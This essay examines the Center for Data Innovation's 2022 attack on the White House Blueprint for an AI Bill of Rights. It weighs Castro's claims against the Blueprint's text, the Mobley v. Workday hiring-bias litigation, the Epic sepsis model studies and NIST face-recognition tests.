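# ITIF's criticism of the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

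## What the Blueprint said and who its critic was

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper on what people in the United States should be able to expect from software that affects their lives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US President, published it on 4 October 2022, under President Biden. It is 73 pages long, sets out five principles and is not binding. Leading civil-rights groups welcomed it, and the White House collected praise from several sources in *What They Are Saying* (2022). The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, condemned it the day it was published in *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong* (2022).

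### From op-ed to white paper

The idea had gone public a year earlier, on 8 October 2021, when WIRED published *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, an opinion piece by Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, and Alondra Nelson, its deputy director for science and society. Lander and Nelson (2021) recalled that Americans adopted the original Bill of Rights soon after ratifying the Constitution, to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and wanted a counterpart for powerful technologies. Their examples of harm included hiring tools that learn the features of a company's existing staff and reject qualified people who differ, and mortgage algorithms that can infer race from a zip code.

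Lander and Nelson suggested four possible rights. People might have a right to know when and how AI influences a decision about their civil rights, and a right to recourse if an algorithm harms them. They might also have a right to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, and from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in their communities. Lander and Nelson wrote that the federal government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy products that failed to respect them, holding its contractors to the same standard, or adopting new laws and regulations to fill gaps. The 2022 white paper imposed none of these measures.

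OSTP opened its consultation on the day the op-ed appeared, with a *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) about biometric technologies. These technologies measure a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, or way of walking or typing, to recognise them or infer their mental or emotional state. OSTP wanted evidence on whether such systems work, how secure they are, whom they harm or help, and how organisations govern them. It limited each answer to ten pages and set a deadline of 15 January 2022.

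It received 130 responses, including ones from Google, Microsoft, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, the American Civil Liberties Union and ITIF. Two public listening sessions on the same subject drew more than 300 people. According to the synopsis commissioned by OSTP and published by IDA, a nonprofit research corporation, opinions ranged widely, but privacy and people's control over their own biometric data came up repeatedly.

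Besides its work on biometrics, OSTP co-hosted six panel discussions with partners such as the Center for American Progress and the Mozilla Foundation. The panels covered consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and healthcare. Some included both executives and advocates. The equal opportunity panel, for example, included the chief executive of Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, and a project director from Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice. OSTP also held private meetings, and its list of participants includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, but not ITIF.

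Talks inside the government took up much of the year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the Blueprint at OSTP until August 2022, described them in an interview with Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He said that broad guidelines are easy enough, but specific ones require understanding what each agency does and which powers it has.

### The five principles

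The principles fill three pages. Most of the rest is a "technical companion", which gives reasons for each principle, cases of harm, a set of expectations and examples of laws or practices already in use. Sorelle Friedler, then an assistant director at OSTP, called the expectations "a sort of checklist for action" at the event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). She meant a checklist for both policymakers and system designers.

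OSTP called the first principle "safe and effective systems", meaning that a system should do what its makers claim and should not endanger anyone. The companion describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals had installed. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. OSTP therefore expects developers to test a system before release, in conditions as close as possible to real use, and to compare it with the procedure it would replace. If people now do the job, the system has to perform at least as well as they do. If it fails, the developer should be prepared not to release it.

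The next principle is "algorithmic discrimination protections". OSTP says algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait. The definition does not mention intent, and OSTP wrote only that such discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances. Among other things, the Blueprint expects organisations to measure how a system's results differ between groups, before and during use. If they find a disparity that disfavours a group, they should document it, justify any continued use, and look for a version of the system with less adverse impact.

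The data privacy principle is that a system should collect only the data its task strictly needs, and that people should have a say over data about themselves. The companion gives detailed guidance on consent. An organisation should ask for consent to one specific use, for a set time and for named recipients, and should ask again if any of those changes.

"Notice and explanation" means telling people that a system is in use and why it produced its result. OSTP cites an older client with disabilities who lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not work out why until a witness revealed in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm to decide eligibility. The Blueprint calls for an explanation with the decision or soon after it. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, OSTP wants developers to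 use only models whose full behaviour they can explain in advance.

Under the last principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a person who can correct a mistake. After a successful appeal, the organisation should enter the new decision throughout its system, undo the consequences of the old one, and take steps to prevent the same error from recurring.

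### Which systems the Blueprint covers

Despite its title, the Blueprint covers any automated system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services, whether or not it counts as AI. OSTP said it chose this scope because technical definitions of AI change as the technology does, and because simpler tools can do the same kinds of harm. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that what counted as AI in October 2022 might be different by November.

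OSTP's Blueprint defines an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation, in whole or in part, to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how a policy is carried out, collect data or observations, or otherwise interact with people or communities. This includes machine learning, ordinary statistics and other data processing. The definition excludes "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting, networking, data storage and cybersecurity, as long as it does not influence a decision or collect data.

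The other condition depends on what is at stake for the people affected. OSTP lists three areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including freedom of speech, voting and protection from discrimination;
- equal opportunities, including access to education, housing, credit and employment;
- critical resources or services, such as healthcare, financial services and government benefits.

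An invented case shows how little technology it takes to fall within these terms. A landlord keeps a spreadsheet that gives every applicant 100 points, takes off 25 for each eviction case ever filed against the applicant, and takes off one more for every ten points by which the applicant's credit score falls below 700. With *e* for the number of filings and *c* for a credit score under 700, the formula is

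score = 100 − 25*e* − (700 − *c*)/10

and the landlord turns down anyone who scores under 60. An applicant with one filing and a credit score of 520 gets 100 − 25 − 18 = 57, and loses the flat.

The landlord's spreadsheet is an automated system under the Blueprint because it uses computation to make or aid a decision, even though it only does arithmetic the landlord could do on paper and nobody would call it artificial intelligence. It also meets the second condition, because the decision concerns housing, which is on OSTP's list of opportunities. An appendix to the Blueprint names tenant screening algorithms among the systems it should cover. The Blueprint doesn't cover the online storage service that holds the landlord's file, which is passive infrastructure. Nor would it cover a similar formula for deciding when to water the lawn, since nobody's rights or opportunities depend on it. A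 landlord who reads the same application and decides on instinct uses no computation, so the Blueprint doesn't apply, though civil-rights law still does.

Once the formula is in scope, the expectations apply to it, so the landlord would check whether it rejects applicants of one race more often than others. If eviction filings closely tracked race, OSTP would call them a proxy, meaning an input that stands in for a protected trait, and the landlord should drop them or at least limit their weight. The rejected applicant would learn that the landlord had used a formula and that the filing had lowered the score by 25 points, from 82. The applicant could also ask a person to review the decision, in case, for example, the earlier landlord had sued the wrong tenant. OSTP asked only for measures "proportionate" to the harm or the risk of it, so how much of this a small landlord would have to do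 is a matter of judgement.

### Legal standing

The Blueprint does not oblige anyone, including companies and federal agencies, to follow it. A disclaimer on its second page calls it "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change any statute or regulation, or direct how anyone should interpret one, and it creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the government. It also places no limit on the lawful activities of the police, the intelligence services or the military. OSTP cautioned that an organisation could adopt the principles and still fall short of what existing law requires.

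In a separate passage, OSTP wrote that some of the Blueprint's protections "are already required by the U.S. Constitution" or implemented under existing statutes. It gave as examples legal limits on government surveillance and on searches, civil-rights laws against discrimination, and safety rules for medical devices. It also said that some of the additional protections would need new laws, or new policies and practices. It took no position on any bill then before Congress or a state legislature.

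OSTP did not sort its expectations into those that restate the law and those that go beyond it, and the companion gives only partial guidance on which are which. Lenders, for instance, must already explain some credit refusals to consumers, and OSTP offered this as a model of notice and explanation. It wrote that its expectations on discrimination would reinforce legal protections and also "extend beyond them", even where no specific protection was clearly established. It said plainly that the United States had no comprehensive law on personal data, only a patchwork for fields such as health, education and credit.

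### ITIF, the Center and Daniel Castro

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. It is a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan, and its mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". On its website, ITIF now says that innovation is "almost always a force for good", and that economies usually do best when businesses, including large ones, compete under relatively few restrictions, with some "smart state action" in support. It also says that the quality of life is more than a sum of narrowly defined individual rights. It believes a firm should not face different regulatory requirements from its competitors just because it operates digitally, although it grants that the same level of protection may require different means.

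The Center for Data Innovation ("the Center") is the part of ITIF that works on data and AI, with staff in Washington, London and Brussels. According to its *About the Center*, it promotes policies "designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation" in business and government.

Corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund ITIF's work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, but not how much each gave. In July 2026 the list included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which build AI systems or the chips that run them. It also included companies with other main businesses, such as Pfizer, Walmart and Norfolk Southern, and one anonymous donor. The list does not show who funded ITIF in 2022.

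ITIF gave OSTP its views nine months before the Blueprint came out, in *RFI Response* (2022), dated 14 January, by Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, and Daniel Castro. They objected to the umbrella term "biometric technology" because, they argued, recognising a face and guessing an emotion are completely different tasks with different risks. They also wanted policymakers to judge a technology by its best examples, not by the average. They acknowledged that software that tracks a delivery driver's eyes might let an employer infer which drivers have autism, and that emotion recognition had little scientific support. But they opposed strict limits or bans, and asked instead for more independent public testing, more diverse datasets, voluntary privacy guidelines for virtual reality, and performance standards for systems the federal government buys, including error rates by age, race and gender.

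Castro joined ITIF in 2007 and signed that response as its vice president. The Center's statement of 4 October 2022 lists him as its director. ITIF announced in September 2025 that he would succeed Atkinson as president (ITIF, 2025), and he took over on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). The author's note to his *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* lists him as president of ITIF and as founder and director of the Center.

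## The Center's statement of 4 October 2022

Castro opened his statement by calling the Blueprint "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights". In fewer than 250 words, he made five main claims:

- Existing laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance apply equally to digital and non-digital risks, so Americans do not need laws, regulations or guidelines that deal only with algorithms.
- The Blueprint vilifies AI and vastly overstates its risks.
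- This makes it harder for the United States to compete with China, and puts graduates off careers in AI.
- AI systems would improve fastest under a national strategy to speed up their development and adoption.
- The Biden administration would do more for Americans by pressing Congress to vote on a comprehensive data protection law than by promoting non-binding guidelines.

Castro gave no figures, studies or court cases for any of his claims. He supported the first by citing the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and the second by quoting a phrase from the Blueprint's foreword. He asserted the rest without support. That's normal for a press statement on the day of publication, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out whether he was right.

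People have also credited the statement with arguments it doesn't contain. *6 Reactions to the White House's AI Bill of Rights*, a press round-up that ITIF reposted, introduced it as "a very different take" and said Castro was worried about the effect of new regulations on industry. In October 2022 he did not mention what regulations would cost businesses, though he made that argument in February 2023.

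### Existing law

Castro started from the premise that the relevant laws are technology-neutral, meaning they forbid an outcome, such as biased hiring, whether a person or a machine produces it. OSTP did not dispute this, and the Blueprint acknowledges that existing law already requires some of the protections. Castro and OSTP disagreed about whether those laws are enough.

In his *Ten Principles* of February 2023, Castro explained the argument under the heading "Enforce existing rules". An employer must obey discrimination law whether a human or a computer helps decide whom to hire, and a lender must obey fair lending rules whether or not it uses AI to assess credit risk. He wanted regulators to explain how they would apply their rules to AI, offer guidance to organisations adopting it, and ask the public about possible problems. He cited the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),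 which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as examples of agencies already doing such work.

This is milder than the 2022 statement, in which Castro listed "guidelines" among the things Americans did not need. He may have meant to reject only general principles from the White House, not an agency's explanation of the rules it enforces, but he did not draw that distinction at the time.

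### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit that began in the same month as Castro's 2023 report has tested his claim. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him. He sued under laws that long predate the software, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967.

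Workday replied that those laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that the statutes apply to an employer's agents, and that a vendor can become an agent if employers give it a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants. This holds whether the vendor uses people or software, she found, because treating the two differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Workday had also suggested leaving the matter to legislators, but Lin answered that there was "no need to wait for a legislative fix".

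That is close to what Castro had said in October 2022, and it is the best support for his statement. A software company argued the opposite. But the law was less settled than his statement implied. Lin ruled at an early stage, when a judge has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, and the appeals court above her had not decided whether outside vendors could be liable as agents.

She also described a gap in liability if they could not. In her example, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Unless the vendor counted as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

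The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had speculated that there might be "hundreds of millions" of them, but Lin wrote that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

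On 6 March 2026, she confirmed that job applicants can sue under the age discrimination law over a practice that unintentionally harms older people (HR Dive, 2026). Federal appeals courts covering two other parts of the country have held that they cannot. Castro was right that the law treats biased programs and biased recruiters equally, but older applicants in those places cannot bring such a claim against either.

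Lin ruled in June 2026 that Workday could also face claims under California law from people who lived and applied elsewhere, because it had allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin also allowed a claim that the software detects signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history, to proceed. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology evaluates only job qualifications.

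The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to turn the suit into a class action. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports the plaintiffs' claim that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

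### Where existing law falls short

Mobley had trouble even showing that software had rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Lin accepted that emails sent in the middle of the night made an automated decision plausible, which was enough to let the case continue, but most rejected applicants won't have such good evidence.

In its latest filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000 applicants. One of those features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Each employer chooses whether to switch it on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence,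 from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

Workday offers this as a reason to doubt that its software caused the rejections, and the court may agree. It also illustrates why OSTP wanted notice and explanation. If employers had followed the Blueprint, each applicant would have known whether an automated system played a part. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contained no ages. Organisations could have produced that evidence before anyone went to court by making the comparisons between groups that the Blueprint calls for.

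Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* likewise argues, more generally, that people usually don't know how algorithms work and that nobody knows how widely companies follow civil-rights law online. Brookings recommended a new commission to examine whether existing laws were keeping up. In his 2022 statement, Castro offered no answer to the problem that a law can forbid a biased decision without giving the person affected any way to discover the bias.

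The Fourth Amendment does not help much here either. It restrains the government, as Castro's own sentence about it makes clear, but does not stop a private employer, landlord or social media company from collecting data about people or using it to make decisions about them. Much of the Blueprint concerns such organisations, and under its disclaimer it does not limit the lawful activities of the police and intelligence services. Castro's only legal example therefore comes from an area in which OSTP asked for relatively little.

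In 2024, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Even if Workday had known of a discriminatory effect, that would not have been enough. His disparate impact claims survived. Under that doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without adequate justification, whatever anyone intended. To succeed, Mobley has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. Many cases about algorithms are likely to depend on this doctrine, since a program has no motives and its designers may never have wanted the result.

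On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on this basis. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the order applied to the EEOC, which had backed Mobley in court, and to the Justice Department. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on AI in hiring. In 2023 Castro had cited the EEOC's work on algorithms as an example of how existing law could deal with the problem.

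The order did not repeal any statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Lin let the age claim go forward as a group action 23 days after the order. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reported that AARP, which represents older Americans, has since supported the disparate-impact theory in the case. HR Dive notes that several states have passed their own laws against discrimination by automated systems. But without federal agencies involved, more of the enforcement falls to people like Mobley, who have to get their evidence through years of litigation.

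Castro could hardly have foreseen this in 2022, and the Blueprint would not have prevented it, because it was not binding either. But the claim that existing law is enough was partly a prediction about enforcement, and at the federal level that prediction now looks wrong.

### The charge of vilification

Castro wrote that the Blueprint vilifies "digital technologies like AI" as "among the great challenges posed to democracy". The second phrase comes from the first sentence of the foreword, but he changed what it refers to. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy applied it to "the use of technology, data, and automated systems in ways that threaten" the public's rights, which is a criticism of harmful uses of technology, not of the technology itself.

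Castro also left out the next paragraph, in which OSTP credited automated systems with "extraordinary benefits". Its examples were technology that helps farmers grow food more efficiently, computers that predict storm paths, and algorithms that identify diseases. OSTP praised "the power of American innovation" and wrote that these tools could "make life better for everyone". Castro's sentence therefore misreports the foreword.

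His criticism is stronger if it is about emphasis. OSTP opened with the threat to democracy, and before mentioning any benefits it listed medical systems that had proved unsafe, ineffective or biased, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced inequities, and social media companies that tracked people without their knowledge. It called these problems "well documented" and wrote that people used such tools "too often" to limit others' opportunities. The technical companion mainly uses cases of harm to explain why each principle matters. None of its standard sections covers what people would lose if organisations used less automation.

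The Blueprint's title keeps Lander and Nelson's comparison with the original Bill of Rights, so a reader could reasonably conclude that OSTP was likening AI to an overbearing state. Castro probably had this in mind when he called the document an insult to AI, although he did not explain the remark.

Castro also complained that officials had labelled AI "dangerous, biased, and ineffective." OSTP had used nearly the same words, but about particular medical systems that had failed patients, not the technology as a whole.

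The evidence on either side was too limited to show whether the Blueprint "vastly" overstates the risks. Castro did not dispute any of the Blueprint's cases or estimate how common such harms are. OSTP cited sources for the cases, but a collection of failures doesn't show how often systems fail, and the phrase "too often" doesn't give a rate.

### China, graduates and a national strategy

In October 2022, Castro said that OSTP's claims about AI were making it harder to compete with China. The only mechanism he suggested was recruitment. He asked what recent graduate would want to build something that the nation's highest officials had described in such terms, but cited no survey of students and no figures on enrolment or hiring. Official criticism may put some people off a career in AI, but it might also attract people who want to make the technology safer, and salaries probably matter more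 than what a white paper says.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), which represents American businesses, raised the same worry more carefully that day. Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president at its technology centre, said that some of the recommendations "could handcuff America's ability to compete" if policymakers turned them into rules. His claim is easier to defend because he blamed possible future regulation rather than the White House's choice of words. He argued that the definition of "automated systems" was so broad that basic computing might face the same oversight as highly complex systems. The definition is indeed broad and can cover even a landlord's spreadsheet, but Crenshaw left out the Blueprint's other condition, which concerns what is at stake for people, and its call for proportionate measures.

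Castro's proposal for a national strategy assumes that systems will improve fastest if the country concentrates on developing and adopting them. This is partly right, since developers learn from use and customers pay for products that work. But the Blueprint's sepsis example shows the limits of relying on adoption, because hospitals were already using that model widely when an independent study exposed its faults. Castro evidently valued such studies, as he and Omaar had asked OSTP in January 2022 for more independent public testing of biometric systems. A strategy for adoption could include such testing, but he did not mention it in October.

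Castro's call for a data protection law is consistent with the claim that existing laws suffice if he objected only to laws that single out algorithms, since a general privacy law would cover a company's paper files as well as its AI. He did not explain why the administration had to choose between publishing the Blueprint and lobbying Congress. A privacy bill was awaiting a House vote at the time but never received one.

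### Other reactions from industry

The technology industry was divided over the Blueprint. BSA and SIIA, two software trade associations, welcomed it. The Chamber agreed with Castro about competition and the need for a national privacy law, but it did not call the document an insult or argue that existing law made it unnecessary. It wanted voluntary, risk-based frameworks like the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was then developing.

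In a letter to OSTP's new director on 17 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) raised objections more specific than any in Castro's statement. It argued that the Blueprint confused data privacy with AI, and that it was "pointless" to give outside auditors full access to a system while there were no agreed standards for auditing AI. The lack of standards was a difficulty, but it could equally be a reason to develop them.

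The Chamber also complained that OSTP had not consulted openly enough and that its only formal request for information had been about biometrics. The second point is true, and it is a fair criticism of a document that covers subjects ranging from credit scoring to healthcare. But OSTP had also gathered views in other ways, including at a private meeting with the Chamber.

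## The argument that the harms are not specific to AI

Castro gave a fuller argument in his *Ten Principles* of February 2023, four months after condemning the Blueprint. He wrote that many of the concerns behind calls to regulate AI "are not actually about AI", and used the Blueprint as his example. Its concerns include bias in hiring and credit scoring, a lack of recourse for people who get bad decisions, and weak consumer privacy, all of which exist without AI. He called fixing only the part of a problem that involves AI "AI myopia", and said regulators should tackle all biased hiring, whether by people or by AI.

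He thought this narrow focus took attention away from people working on the whole problem. His main example was wrongful arrests. He argued that face recognition had dominated headlines and congressional hearings at the expense of police reforms that might prevent more such arrests. A ban on police use of the technology would prevent only the wrongful arrests it causes. He also complained that people who see AI only as a problem overlook its potential to help, for example by making hiring more objective.

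### Two ways to write a hiring rule

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people, all equally qualified, apply to one company. Its recruiters interview 40 of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones, so the ratio of the older group's interview rate to the younger group's is 0.50. A screening program would choose 40 younger and 32 older applicants, a ratio of 0.80. The program is biased, but less so than the recruiters. Legislators could set a minimum ratio of 0.75 or 0.90, and apply it to all hiring or only to hiring that uses AI.

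| Rule | Recruiters (0.50) | Program (0.80) | Company's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hiring, at least 0.75 | Illegal | Legal | Switch to the program |
| AI hiring only, at least 0.75 | Not covered | Legal | Switch if the program is worth the cost of compliance |
| All hiring, at least 0.90 | Illegal | Illegal | Improve one or the other |
| AI hiring only, at least 0.90 | Not covered | Illegal | Keep the recruiters |

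The last rule is meant to protect older applicants, but it leaves them with 20 interviews instead of 32. Castro was right to point out this danger. A rule that covers all hiring never rewards a company for keeping the more biased method.

But the table leaves out existing law, which already forbids recruiters to discriminate by age. Duties on AI would add to that law, so the practical question is whether they would cost enough to make companies give up better tools. There are also reasons to treat software differently. If hundreds of employers use the same program, one fault can make all of them reject the same person. A tester can also rerun a program on the same application with only the applicant's age changed, which is hard to do with a recruiter who remembers the first version.

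OSTP did not propose a fixed ratio. Under the Blueprint, the company could use the program because it does better than the recruiters, but should justify the remaining gap and look for a less biased version. That probably wouldn't drive the company back to its recruiters, but it does add work only for the better method.

It's also unclear how many real tools resemble the program in the table. Castro wrote only that AI "could" make hiring more objective, and cited no study. OSTP described a tool that learned from a company's mostly male workforce and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Either side could use this case, because the imbalance predated the software but the software turned it into a reason to reject women.

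### The cost of extra duties

Several of Castro's other principles support a related argument that special rules for AI delay its benefits. The first is to avoid "pro-human biases", which means that whatever is legal for a person should generally be legal for an AI system, and whatever is illegal for a person should be illegal for AI. For example, if a security guard may check the identity of people entering a building, a machine should be allowed to as well. He counted higher standards and additional obligations as penalties on AI. He also criticised licensing rules that reserve legal or medical work for human professionals even where software performs as well, arguing that the professionals on licensing boards may not want the competition.

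The Blueprint's performance test is fair by this measure, because software passes if it matches the people it would replace. The Blueprint also calls for notifying people and offering them a human alternative, which are extra obligations of the kind Castro opposed. But his rule works best when a machine does the same thing as a person. According to ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), law enforcement agencies in San Diego ran 25,102 face searches against a database of 1.8 million mugshots in 2018. No guard could do that by eye, so the law on what guards may do is a poor guide to how such searches should be regulated.

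Castro also wanted regulators to set standards for results and let companies choose their methods. For example, he wanted regulators to make lenders confirm that their credit models assess risk accurately for every protected group, rather than make them train the models on diverse data. OSTP asked for both standards for results and particular methods. Castro's objection applies to its calls for representative data and public consultation, but not to its tests for disparities. His own lending rule would need similar tests, since a lender can only show that a model works for every group by checking each one.

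Castro distinguished the direct expense of compliance from indirect losses, such as lower investment and fewer chances to use new technology. His example came from the European Commission's impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, which considered recruitment software that the law might keep off the market. The Commission concluded that the right to non-discrimination outweighed the lost business. Castro replied that the software might itself reduce discrimination. His reply depends on whether the software does so, and evidence on hiring tools is lacking.

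He gave no estimate of how long regulation delays useful AI or how much people lose as a result. He wrote that indirect costs can exceed direct ones, citing an August 2022 ITIF paper on data protection. He cited ITIF's 2010 review of research on regulation and innovation across industries for the claim that compliance takes money from other business activities. OSTP, by contrast, had argued that strong safety rules "can enhance innovation", and gave car safety as its example. Extra duties would probably cause some delay, but neither side showed how much there would be with AI.

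### The sepsis model

The Blueprint's sepsis case gives a rough idea of what one hospital system would have lost by waiting. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The sepsis prediction model came from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

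The model's "area under the curve" was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. About 12% of its alerts were correct, and the other 6,128 were false alarms.

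Most of the patients the model caught were already getting antibiotics promptly. The other 183 had the most to gain from an alert. If the university had refused to use the model until someone tested it independently, it would have given up roughly 183 chances to treat sepsis earlier over more than ten months, and spared its staff more than 6,000 false alarms. Those chances matter, but a better model would have caught more such patients with fewer interruptions.

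Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' hypothetical scenario lacked the required validation. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and said the two sides had defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated each one from when a clinician acted. The model had therefore partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. Results also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

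Castro could fairly say that this problem isn't specific to AI. Doctors miss sepsis too, and a poor blood test with inflated accuracy figures could mislead hospitals in the same way. The general remedy is to make sellers of medical tools prove that their products work. For software, that means much the same as the realistic testing and independent evaluation the Blueprint calls for. A performance standard of the kind Castro favours would also need such tests.

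Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. The new version beat the old one at every site, but false alarms remained common. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Outside scrutiny evidently didn't stop Epic from improving its product, although a published study costs a company less than a legal duty to test.

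### Too narrow or too broad?

Another of Castro's principles was to define AI precisely. He noted that an early version of the EU's AI Act would probably have covered basic spreadsheet software such as Microsoft Excel, and warned that broad definitions impose heavy costs on ordinary products. The Blueprint is just as broad by design, because simpler tools can cause the same harms.

The Center may not be able to criticise the Blueprint both for singling out algorithms and for reaching beyond AI. In *Ten Principles*, Castro made only the first criticism of the Blueprint. Crenshaw of the Chamber of Commerce had made the second. Castro's principle against broad definitions is also limited to cases where policymakers "only intend to regulate" machine learning that people cannot interpret, and OSTP intended to cover much more.

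Someone could still consistently believe that the law should treat all hiring alike and that any special rules for software should cover as little software as possible. But a narrower definition leaves out more of the harmful decisions, which makes AI myopia worse. Wong and colleagues explain that Epic's original sepsis model used penalised logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a probability by adding up weighted factors. The Blueprint uses this model as an example, but a rule limited to uninterpretable machine learning might well have missed it.

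OSTP's broad scope therefore answers part of Castro's objection, although it still leaves out people who make biased decisions without a computer.

### Face recognition and the best algorithms

In January 2022, ITIF advised OSTP to judge biometric technologies by their best examples. For face recognition, ITIF relied on *The Critics Were Wrong*, in which Michael McLaughlin and Castro had analysed tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They concluded that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences in error rates between demographic groups.

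Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They measured false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person, and false positives, where it matches photos of two different people. Most algorithms performed unequally across demographic groups. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. But some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives.

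ITIF was therefore right about some of the best search algorithms, and it acknowledged that most of those tested worked better on men and people with lighter skin. Its case was weaker for algorithms that compare one photo with another. ITIF looked at 17 of the best, set so that they wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of white men. More than half wrongly matched at most three in 10,000 pairs of Black men, Asian men or white women. Several did worse, and even three in 10,000 is three times the rate for white men.

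ITIF argued that such gaps matter little when errors are so rare. This is reasonable for unlocking a phone, but less so for searching a large database, because rare errors add up over many comparisons. Suppose a shop compares each visitor with 10,000 photos of other people from the same demographic group. An error rate of one in 10,000 produces an average of one false match per visitor, and a rate of three in 10,000 produces three. The shop could choose a stricter setting, though, and some search algorithms work differently.

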